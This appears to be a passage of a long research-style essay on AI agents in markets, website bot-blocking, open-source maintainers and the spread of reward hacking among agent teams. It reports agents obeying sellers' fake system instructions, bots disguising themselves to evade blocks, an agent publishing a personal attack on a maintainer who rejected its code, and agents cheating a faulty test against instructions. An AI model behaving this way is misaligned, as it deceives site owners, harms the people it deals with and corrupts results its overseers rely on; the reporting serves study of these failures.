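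The agents were reasonably good at shopping. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models earned their customers more than they would have by picking at random among restaurants with the right menu, or by picking the cheapest of those without checking its features. When given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. The small open model Qwen3-14b did badly, sometimes buying from several businesses indiscriminately and sometimes never paying.

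### How often the first proposal won

Bansal and colleagues then compared how often buyers chose the first, second and third proposals they received. Depending on the model and the market, buyers chose the first 60 to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

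The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three listed businesses about equally often. Only the small model Qwen3-4B strongly preferred one position, choosing the business listed last 57.1% of the time among restaurants and 66.7% among contractors.

First-proposal bias in the stronger models more likely comes from when they stop looking, since they evidently don't just prefer whatever comes first. A list shows every option at once, while an agent can pay for the first proposal before the second one arrives. If this explanation is right, making the agent wait for other proposals could remove the bias.

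Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their offers. Their test of proposal order doesn't establish this by itself. They describe the three businesses in the list test as identical, and if the competing proposals were identical too, a buyer lost nothing by taking the first. Testing whether speed matters more than quality would require later proposals that are better than the first. The samples may also have been small. The rates for GPT-4.1 match 9 and 2 choices out of 15, and Qwen3-4B's 57.1% matches 4 out of 7, although larger samples could produce the same percentages.

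Another of their experiments suggests that the bias harms customers. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, total customer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. (They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.) They suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, and that some of these then reply first. The longer conversations may also have confused the agents, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

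The researchers also tested whether businesses could win customers by cheating. Some claimed fake awards or made up reviews, while others warned of food poisoning at their competitors. The crudest put fake system instructions in their descriptions, ordering agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to businesses that used fake instructions. Although Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation, in some conditions it still took the first proposal every time instead of waiting for a better one.

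### When caution delays a reply

The experiment varied the order of proposals but not how careful the sellers were. Its results apply to caution only if careful sellers reply later, which depends on what they do before replying.

Suppose two restaurants offer the same meal for $10, and the customer's agent pays whichever replies first. Each restaurant's AI takes between two and six seconds to write a reply, with every time in that range equally likely. One restaurant also checks that it has the ingredients.

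| What the careful restaurant does before replying | Added delay | Its share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | None | 50% |
| Looks up its stock in a database | 0.1 seconds | 48% |
| Has a second AI model review the offer | 2 seconds | 13% |
| Asks the cook | 5 minutes | 0% |

A delay of a tenth of a second makes little difference here because reply times vary by several seconds, though it would be far too slow on a stock exchange. An agent that asks a person before replying loses every order. The restaurant could avoid that delay by having the cook update the stock list each morning, before any customer writes. A first-offer buyer therefore penalises only the checks that a seller makes after the request arrives.

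If the other restaurant has run out of ingredients one time in ten and gives no refunds, its customers bear the cost. When the meal is worth $20 to the customer, a checked order leaves them $10 better off. An unchecked order does the same nine times out of ten but leaves them $10 worse off the other time, for an average gain of $8. With automatic refunds, the average gain would be $9, and the careless restaurant would lose some income too. Bad reviews could also reduce its future orders.

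But a buyer that waited for both proposals might not choose the careful restaurant, because both would offer the same meal for $10. The careful restaurant would have to mention its check, and the buyer would need a reason to believe it, since the other restaurant could make the same claim.

Even if careful sellers lose orders, they might not become rarer. The agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from one purchase to the next, and no business closed, expanded or copied a competitor. So the claim that a first-offer market would drive careful sellers out is an inference from who wins each sale.

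### What first place is worth in money

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how often AI buyers pick the first option and how much they would pay for it, which can't be inferred from how often they pick it. The researchers showed AI models two matching products, either headphones or coffee machines, and asked which one to recommend. Then they raised the price of one product until the model recommended it only half the time. The increase at that point is what the product's advantage was worth to the model.

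Across the main tests, GPT-4o chose the product shown first 56.3% of the time, and about 65% of the time when the two products were otherwise similar. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose it about 97% of the time. When two products were identical, including in price, every model nearly always chose the first. But for the models that responded to price, being shown first offset a price difference of at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones. The figure was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and another small model, Nova Micro, which barely responded to price.

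These results are a reason to read the Magentic Marketplace figures cautiously. A buyer that always takes the first of several equal offers might switch to a later one for a small discount. But Buecheler and colleagues showed both products at once, so their models could not buy one before seeing the other. They also tested mostly older models, with a prompt that allowed only "Left" or "Right" as an answer. To run the equivalent test with proposals, researchers would send the cheaper one a few seconds later and measure how large the discount must be before buyers start to wait for it.

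A seller's wording can be worth much more than first place. Describing headphones as a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price to GPT-4o, and "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%. The researchers stipulated that every claim was true, but the models had no way to check. A seller that makes only claims it can support could therefore be at a disadvantage with some buyers, even if it replies quickly.

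### Settling too early and holding out too long

Sellers can also settle too early. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI models sold a product to one of several buyers with secret budgets. Each buyer opened with an offer, and the seller then negotiated in separate private chats. The seller had too few messages to bargain with everyone at length, so it had to choose whom to pursue.

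Standard models, including those built for reasoning, tended to focus on whoever made a high bid early. Suppose the product costs the seller $50. One buyer opens at $60 but can't go above $65, while another opens at $52 and could pay $100. A seller that pursues the first buyer can make at most $15, when it could have made up to $50 from the second. To avoid this, the seller has to explore the alternatives. Making it wait would not help, because all the opening offers are in before it says anything.

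The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to negotiate as a seller, rewarding it for the profit on each deal and penalizing it for agreeing to a price below cost. The model learned to start with a high price and probe what different buyers could afford. It captured substantially more of the possible profit than leading general-purpose models did, and it also did well with negotiating styles and budgets it had not seen in training.

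Newer models can have the opposite problem. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), 11 AI buyers and 11 AI sellers traded a single good for five rounds, each knowing only its own limit price. The ideal result was six trades per round at around $2. The software picked the next trader at random, so no agent could gain by being fast.

GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round and achieved 36% to 67% of the possible gains. Its agents often improved their offers one cent at a time and ran out of turns before agreeing. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini traded more readily and achieved 91% in the last round. Human traders in the 1962 experiment that Struski and colleagues copied made five to seven trades per round, at prices much closer to the ideal.

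This experiment didn't retest first-proposal bias, because the traders saw one best price on each side and did not have to wait for several sellers to reply. The researchers also told the agents to maximise profit without saying how to weigh a better price against the risk of making no deal. Still, the results make it hard to argue that language models always take the first acceptable deal. Whether they settle too early or too late seems to depend on the model, the instructions and the rules of the market.

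### Markets for real belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' actual possessions. For its *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then represented each of them in a Slack channel. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The channel called on agents in random order, so a faster agent did not get more turns. The agents also never consulted their owners, so none could lose a deal by stopping to ask. In at least one case, an agent that hadn't checked with its owner bought him the exact snowboard he already had.

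Even with speed removed as a factor, the choice of model mattered. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one. In two of the versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals on average. When Opus sold an item in one version and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it for the same person to the same buyer for $38.

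The owners' instructions made less difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but the higher asking prices they had set explained nearly all of the gap. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay significantly less.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests why instructions to bargain hard had so little effect. Opus asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Being told to bargain hard doesn't help an agent judge what a ruby is worth or whether another buyer might be interested. This is only one sale, though, and Anthropic did not establish the cause.

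People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice that they had done worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, a moderate preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected.

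Customers of an AI buyer that takes the first offer would have even less information for judging it, because they would never see the offers that came too late. If they can't tell that their agent is costing them money, they have no reason to replace it, and sellers will keep competing to reply first.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), looked at how well agents know what their owners want. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agents' preferences matched their owners' in 61% of the possible pairs. The agents traded well, and the results fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. Anthropic re-ran the markets dozens of times and again found that the model affected negotiations more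 than the instructions did.

If two books are offered in random order, an agent that takes the first gets the one its owner prefers half the time. An agent that waits and compares them gets it 61% of the time, which is better but still far from what the owner could do. A buyer gains more from comparing prices, because it can read those without knowing its owner's taste.

### Making buyers compare

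The simplest fix is to collect proposals for a fixed time before the buyer can pay, much as a batch auction does with orders. With a ten-second wait in the restaurant example, the careful restaurant could do the database lookup and the second AI's review without losing orders, but asking the cook would still take too long. The length of the wait therefore determines which checks sellers can make and still compete. It would have to vary by purchase, since a buyer can wait a day for proposals on a new roof but not on lunch.

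Waiting also creates a problem for sellers, who have to keep their offers open. A restaurant with one free table must either hold it for a customer who may choose somewhere else or risk promising it to two people.

The technical standards for AI shopping don't yet deal with agents that take the first offer. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) calls allocation, the rules for deciding who gets what, the missing layer in these standards. A payment credential can show that an agent may spend its owner's money, but not that it looked at more than one offer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses auctions as a fair way for agents to divide scarce resources.

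A platform could also shuffle the proposals before the buyer sees them, to hide which arrived first. Sellers would then gain nothing by replying sooner, provided they met the deadline. But an agent that always takes the first proposal on the page would then be picking a seller at random, which is fair to the sellers but of little use to the agent's owner. The buyer could instead evaluate the proposals twice, in opposite orders, and look more closely if the two answers differ.

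Training could improve how a buyer chooses. Liu and colleagues rewarded a seller for profit, and a developer could reward a buyer using the utility formula from Magentic Marketplace. The reward would have to reflect what the customer received, not what the seller promised. Otherwise, the buyer would learn to prefer sellers that make promises without checking whether they can keep them.

Buyers don't need to agree among themselves to wait. A broker that kept its checks while others dropped them could lose customers, but a shopping agent that takes ten seconds to compare offers gets its owner a better deal whatever other agents do. The exception is when goods are scarce, because if a hundred agents want the last concert ticket, one that stops to compare will probably miss it.

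Comparing more offers could also make caution more time-consuming for sellers. Shahidi and colleagues warn that making contact easier can cause congestion, and point to employers who now receive several times as many job applications. Suppose a contractor spends two minutes checking the schedule before each quote. Each sale requires an average of six minutes of checking if every customer asks three contractors, but 200 minutes if every customer's agent asks 100. Most contractors would then stop checking. They could avoid the extra work by giving rough quotes automatically and checking the schedule only after a customer has provisionally chosen them, as long as the customer's agent waits for confirmation before paying.

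## When blocking falls on the agents that identify themselves

A shopping agent that waits to compare offers needs access to sellers' websites, but many websites now block automated visitors. Agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. A site that blocks them may get fewer automated visitors, but a larger share of those that remain will be hiding their identity.

### How a site recognises a bot

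Every request for a web page carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request. OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, for instance, uses the name GPTBot. The sender writes this line, so another program can easily send Chrome's string.

A site can also check the visitor's IP address. Some operators publish the addresses their bots use, which lets a site catch an impostor that uses the name of Google's crawler but connects from a different address. Sites can refuse traffic from data centres too, since few people browse from there. Neither check helps against an agent that runs on its owner's laptop and uses the owner's home connection.

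The remaining clue is behaviour, such as requesting fifty pages in a second or claiming to be Chrome over a connection with the technical fingerprint of a script. Behavioural checks can expose a visitor that hides everything else, but they are harder to build and sometimes block human visitors. Many sites buy them from companies such as Cloudflare.

A robots.txt file identifies bots only by name. To keep GPTBot out, a site owner lists the bot's name and the pages it should not fetch, but this works only if GPTBot reads the file and complies. The owner can also set the server to refuse every request that carries the name. This stops a bot that ignores robots.txt, but not one that uses another name.

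Suppose 100 honest bots, which give their names and obey robots.txt, visit a site along with 100 disguised ones, which pose as Chrome.

| Defence | Honest bots that get in | Disguised bots that get in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Block by name | 0 | 100 |
| Block by name, plus a behavioural check that catches 20% of disguised bots | 0 | 80 |
| The same, after 30 honest operators disguise their bots | 0 | 104 |

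Blocking by name halves the traffic, which helps an owner with an overloaded server, but it raises disguised bots' share of the automated visitors from half to all. The behavioural check lets in 80% of disguised bots, so it helps only until enough honest operators react. If 25 of them start posing as Chrome, 125 disguised bots arrive and 100 get in, as many as when the site had no defence. If 30 do, 104 get in.

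The 30 newly disguised bots might still be careful in other ways, such as by spacing out their requests. But the owner can no longer tell who runs them, and so has nobody to complain to if one misbehaves.

### Which bots obey robots.txt

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots complied with the robots.txt file of a busy website at their university in early 2025. They used four versions of the file for two weeks each. The original had almost no restrictions. In the second, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, in the third they asked most bots to keep to one section, and in the fourth they asked most bots to stay out altogether. The third and fourth versions exempted eight named bots, mostly search-engine crawlers such as Googlebot.

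| Bot | Does its operator promise to obey? | Waited 30 seconds | Kept to one section | Stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
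| Headless Chrome | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Each percentage is a share of the bot's requests, except for the 30-second wait, where it is a share of the gaps between requests. A score of 100% for staying out means the bot requested only robots.txt. Headless Chrome is a version of the browser that runs without a window, under a program's control. Its name identifies the software but not who is using it.

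Two categories of bot resemble the honest and disguised visitors in the example. When the site asked only for a delay, AI assistants made 2,077 requests and headless browsers made 2,777. Under the full ban, the assistants made 1,126 requests, all for robots.txt, while the headless browsers made 1,282, about 99% of them for pages. The headless browsers therefore made 57% of the two groups' requests under the delay rule and all of the two groups' page fetches under the ban. Their traffic also fell by more than half even though they ignored the ban, so something besides robots.txt was affecting the numbers.

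The ban hardly changed the site's total traffic. Kim and colleagues counted 113,601 visits under the original file and 113,060 under the full ban. These totals include people and the exempt search engines, which had no reason to leave, and the two periods were weeks apart, but an owner hoping to reduce the server's load would still have been disappointed.

The study may understate obedience. The researchers left out bots with fewer than five visits under any version of robots.txt, so a bot that read the ban and rarely returned would have been excluded. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt again within a week, so some apparent disobedience may have been obedience to an old version. Some requests under a well-known name also came from impostors, which makes Applebot's 4% hard to interpret. Still, stale files and impostors don't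 explain why GPTBot and ClaudeBot scored 100% and headless browsers 1%.

An earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite found a similar pattern among seven AI crawlers. Six obeyed robots.txt, as their operators had promised. The seventh, Bytespider, did not, and its operator had made no such promise.

Agents that act for a user are less likely to obey robots.txt than crawlers that gather pages in bulk. Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of only 6 of the 30 agents in their index said explicitly that their crawlers respect robots.txt. For 16 agents, they found no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or how the agent reaches websites. One developer, Browser Use, advertised that its agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

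The agents were just as inconsistent in how they identified themselves. Seven had stable names and published address ranges that a site could check, while six used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Because a signature lets a site confirm where a request came from, signed agents are the easiest to admit and also the easiest to block without mistakes.

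### How many sites say no

Many of the sites that AI companies most want to read block AI crawlers by name. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, and 24% were blocking Google's AI crawler. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sources of C4, a large collection of web text that developers use for training. They estimated that robots.txt files fully restricted at least 5% of the text overall, but at least 28% from the most important and actively maintained sources.

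More recently, the marketing-software company BuzzStream checked 100 leading news sites in Britain and the United States. It reported around the start of 2026 that 79% disallowed at least one bot that collects training data, and 71% disallowed at least one that fetches pages to answer questions. News sites depend on readers seeing their pages, so these figures are weak evidence of how a plumber's website or an online shop treats bots.

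TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, also estimated that 3.3% of AI bot requests ignored these files in late 2024 and 13.3% did in the second quarter of 2025. Its customers are publishers worried about scraping, and it earns more if other publishers start to worry too. The university logs don't have this problem, but they come from one institution and can't confirm the trend. Both sources also miss bots that pass for human visitors.

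### Is fetching a page for a user crawling?

OpenAI's GPTBot collects training data on the company's own schedule, while ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. In 2025, ChatGPT-User stayed out completely when Kim and colleagues asked it to. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that by August 2026, new data showed it reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI's documentation says robots.txt rules may not apply because a user starts these visits.

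The argument has some force. Nobody expects Safari to check robots.txt before it opens a page, and a person who asks ChatGPT to read a page has chosen that page just as a Safari user does. Website owners adopted robots.txt in the 1990s to manage programs that followed links by themselves and could overload a server. Staufer and colleagues quote a similar claim by Perplexity, an AI search company, that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant".

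Publishers reply that they care who sees the page. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, argued this in a brief supporting Amazon against Perplexity. Its members earn most of their money from subscriptions and advertising, and advertisers want evidence that their ads reach people. Some publishers also earn commission when a reader follows a link and buys something. The group therefore wants sites to be able to keep out AI agents and fetchers as well as crawlers, even when a user has given the agent a password.

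Suppose a news site earns 2 cents in advertising each time a person opens an article, so a thousand readers bring in $20. If the same thousand people have an AI assistant fetch and summarise the article, the site serves just as many requests but earns nothing from ads. Users may have chosen these visits, as OpenAI says, but the visits still don't help the publisher pay for its reporting.

A site also can't verify from a request that a person asked for the page. A chatbot might fetch one page or twenty to answer a question, and its operator might keep copies to answer later questions. A site that makes an exception for user requests therefore has to trust the operator about why it fetches pages and whether it keeps them.

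A site owner can still set the server to refuse an agent that ignores robots.txt if the agent gives its name, as ChatGPT-User does. This is much harder if the agent looks like an ordinary browser, as Amazon alleged Perplexity's agent did.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not permit Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a distinctive user-agent string, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Kaba (2025), writing for Amazon in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, said that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November 2025. It alleged that Comet sent exactly the same string as Chrome, according to PPC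 Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered Perplexity in March to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon for its users. The appeals court suspended the order eight days later, before it could take effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

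On August 4, 2026, the appeals court threw the order out. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the judges applied that word to Comet:

1. The user's own browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
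2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions about where to go next, and the browser carries them out.

The judges treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person accessing Amazon. On the facts before them, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil-liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

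The ruling doesn't give every AI agent a right to use every shopping site. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon directly could get a different result, and the court stated that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray mention an earlier dispute in which LinkedIn lost an appeal under the same hacking law to hiQ, a company that scraped its public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction on contract grounds.

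Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so new facts about those servers could matter.

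A day earlier, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a popup stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the store's rules. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

Amazon blocked Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent did not give its name. Withholding its name therefore protects an agent less against a company with Amazon's resources than against a small site that checks only names.

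But Amazon probably would have blocked Muse even if it had identified itself. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, and Meta refused. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon has business reasons as well as security ones, since it complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. A developer that expects to be blocked either way has little reason to make its agent easy to recognise, unless it fears a lawsuit.

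### Open-source projects close their doors

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have a similar problem with strangers' contributions. Anyone can report a security flaw or propose a change, and someone on the project has to read it. AI can write a plausible report in seconds, but checking whether the flaw exists can still take hours.

Curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (January 2026), by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains why the payments were ending. They had totaled more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg blamed careless people as well as AI. The payments stopped at the end of January for everyone, including careful researchers.

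The sender's rule from email explains why ending the payments might help. Suppose a real flaw earns $1,000. If 1 in 50 AI-written guesses is right, someone who sends them makes an average of $20 per report and spends a few cents on computing. Without the reward, guessing earns nothing. A researcher who spends days on a report that is probably right loses far more per report, but might still send it for the reputation or because they use curl.

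Curl still accepted reports, so Stenberg could see when they improved. An early sign came in September 2025, when the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent a long list of problems he had used AI tools to find, and the project fixed about 50 of them. By April 2026, Stenberg said that the flood of worthless AI reports had stopped and that curl was receiving more good reports than ever, almost all written with AI's help. Reading them took him hours a day. The end of the bounty may have driven away some people who were submitting guesses, but better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

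Other projects went further than curl. In January 2026, the drawing-software project tldraw announced that it would automatically close code contributions from outsiders, whether or not they had used AI. This saves its developers from reading bad contributions, but it leaves them no way to notice if the average contribution gets better. A ban based on early bad experiences can therefore stay in place after the reasons for it are gone.

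In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up some code in matplotlib, a Python charting library. The agent ran on OpenClaw, and its website identified it as an AI agent. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name, accused him of prejudice against AI, and speculated that he felt threatened.

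The agent later posted an apology. An anonymous person came forward as its operator and said they had not told it to write the attack, a claim outsiders can't easily verify. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Shambaugh rejected the contribution because the agent was openly an AI. The same code might have been accepted if the agent had posed as a student. But the agent wasn't careful in other respects, and its response to the rejection gave maintainers a new reason to refuse agents altogether.

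### Is this a market for lemons?

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones can drive the good ones out. Used cars are his main example, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. In a simple version of his model, the values of cars to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should change hands.

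But buyers can't see a car's quality, so they will pay only for the average. At a price of $2,000, all owners would sell, and the average car would be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse to pay more than $1,500. At that price, owners of the best cars keep them, and the average car on sale is now worth only $1,125 to a buyer. In general, if the price is p, then

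$$\text{average value to a buyer} = \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{2} = \frac{3p}{4} < p$$

No positive price works, so nobody sells a car.

Curl's reports fit this model fairly well. If reading a report costs $100 of a maintainer's time and a real flaw is worth $1,000 to the project, then when 15% of reports are real, the average report is worth $150 and is worth reading. At 5% the average falls to $50, and a maintainer who can't tell which reports are real would do better to stop reading, even though each real one is worth ten times what it costs to read. Careful researchers who expect nobody to read their reports might then stop sending them, which would lower the average further.

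Curl's maintainers, however, kept reading the reports, and the reports got better. In Akerlof's model, the quality of each car is fixed, but AI tools improve and can turn a careless reporter into a useful one.

The model fits name-based blocking less well. In the model, the owner of a good used car can't prove that it is good, but GPTBot gives its name and obeys robots.txt, and many sites block it because they know what it is. A news site may gain nothing from even a well-behaved crawler if it collects articles for a chatbot that competes for the site's readers, and better information about the crawler's behavior would not change that.

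The operator of a blocked agent can also negotiate for access instead of giving up or disguising the agent. In May 2024, OpenAI signed a licensing agreement with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Blocking a crawler lets a publisher sell access, and an operator whose crawler obeys the block has a reason to buy it. An operator that disguises its crawler can get the same articles for free until someone detects the crawler.

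A recognisable name can also earn a bot an exemption. The strictest robots.txt file that Kim and colleagues tested exempted eight bots and disallowed all others. Search engines send visitors to the sites they index, so site owners have a reason to let them in. But exemptions also tempt other bot operators to use an exempt name. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in their logs, so a name is more useful if the site can verify it.

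But licences and exemptions mostly go to large companies. A publisher will negotiate with OpenAI but probably not with a student whose agent reads forty pages a day. Few site owners would think to exempt that agent either, so it falls under the general rule even if it behaves politely.

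## Whether agents copy the agents they meet, and whether the careless ones multiply

A website's encounters with disguised bots cause lasting change only if they affect how other agents behave or which agents people choose. An agent may imitate a shortcut it sees another agent take, and people may install, copy or keep the agents that get the best results. Researchers have tested imitation in controlled experiments, but the case for adoption still rests mostly on argument.

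### How a cheat spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and some tests for checking its code. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. Passing every test therefore required cheating by writing code just to satisfy the faulty one. A careful agent had to fail that test or report the fault.

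Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's code. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

That comparison could exaggerate the effect, because cheats arose by themselves in some teams and not in others, and some problems may simply have been more tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

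| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example was enough to cause most of the increase. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Luna's 44% cheating rate without any example seems to come mainly from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated. Of the 68 agents that worked without it, in teams with an empty record, 4 cheated. The sentence didn't give permission to cheat, but many agents apparently took it as a hint that nobody would mind.

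### Why rejecting the cheat did so little

Some agents cheat even when the record shows that earlier cheats were rejected or penalised. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all of them labelled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. This lowered cheating from 96% to 68%.

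A likely reason is that the rejected code still showed agents how to pass. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only code they could see that passed, and they could run the tests themselves to check. The "rejected" label meant that the reviewer disapproved of the method, but it didn't give agents another way to pass.

A filter can therefore keep cheats from reaching the customer while cheating still spreads among the agents. Suppose six agents see each rejected cheat, and each then has a 34% chance of cheating, as in the reviewer experiment. One cheat would be followed by about two more on average, although some of those agents would have cheated anyway. The reviewer might catch all of them, but its workload would keep growing. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

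Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the software had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Overall, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings.

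The planted cheater can't have caused all of this, since only six agents in each network could see its code. Vaid suspected that seeing honest neighbours fail had also encouraged some agents to cheat. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The task mattered too. About a third of the agents in the networks worked on a different problem, and none of those 3,055 cheated.

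### When honest work dilutes the cheats

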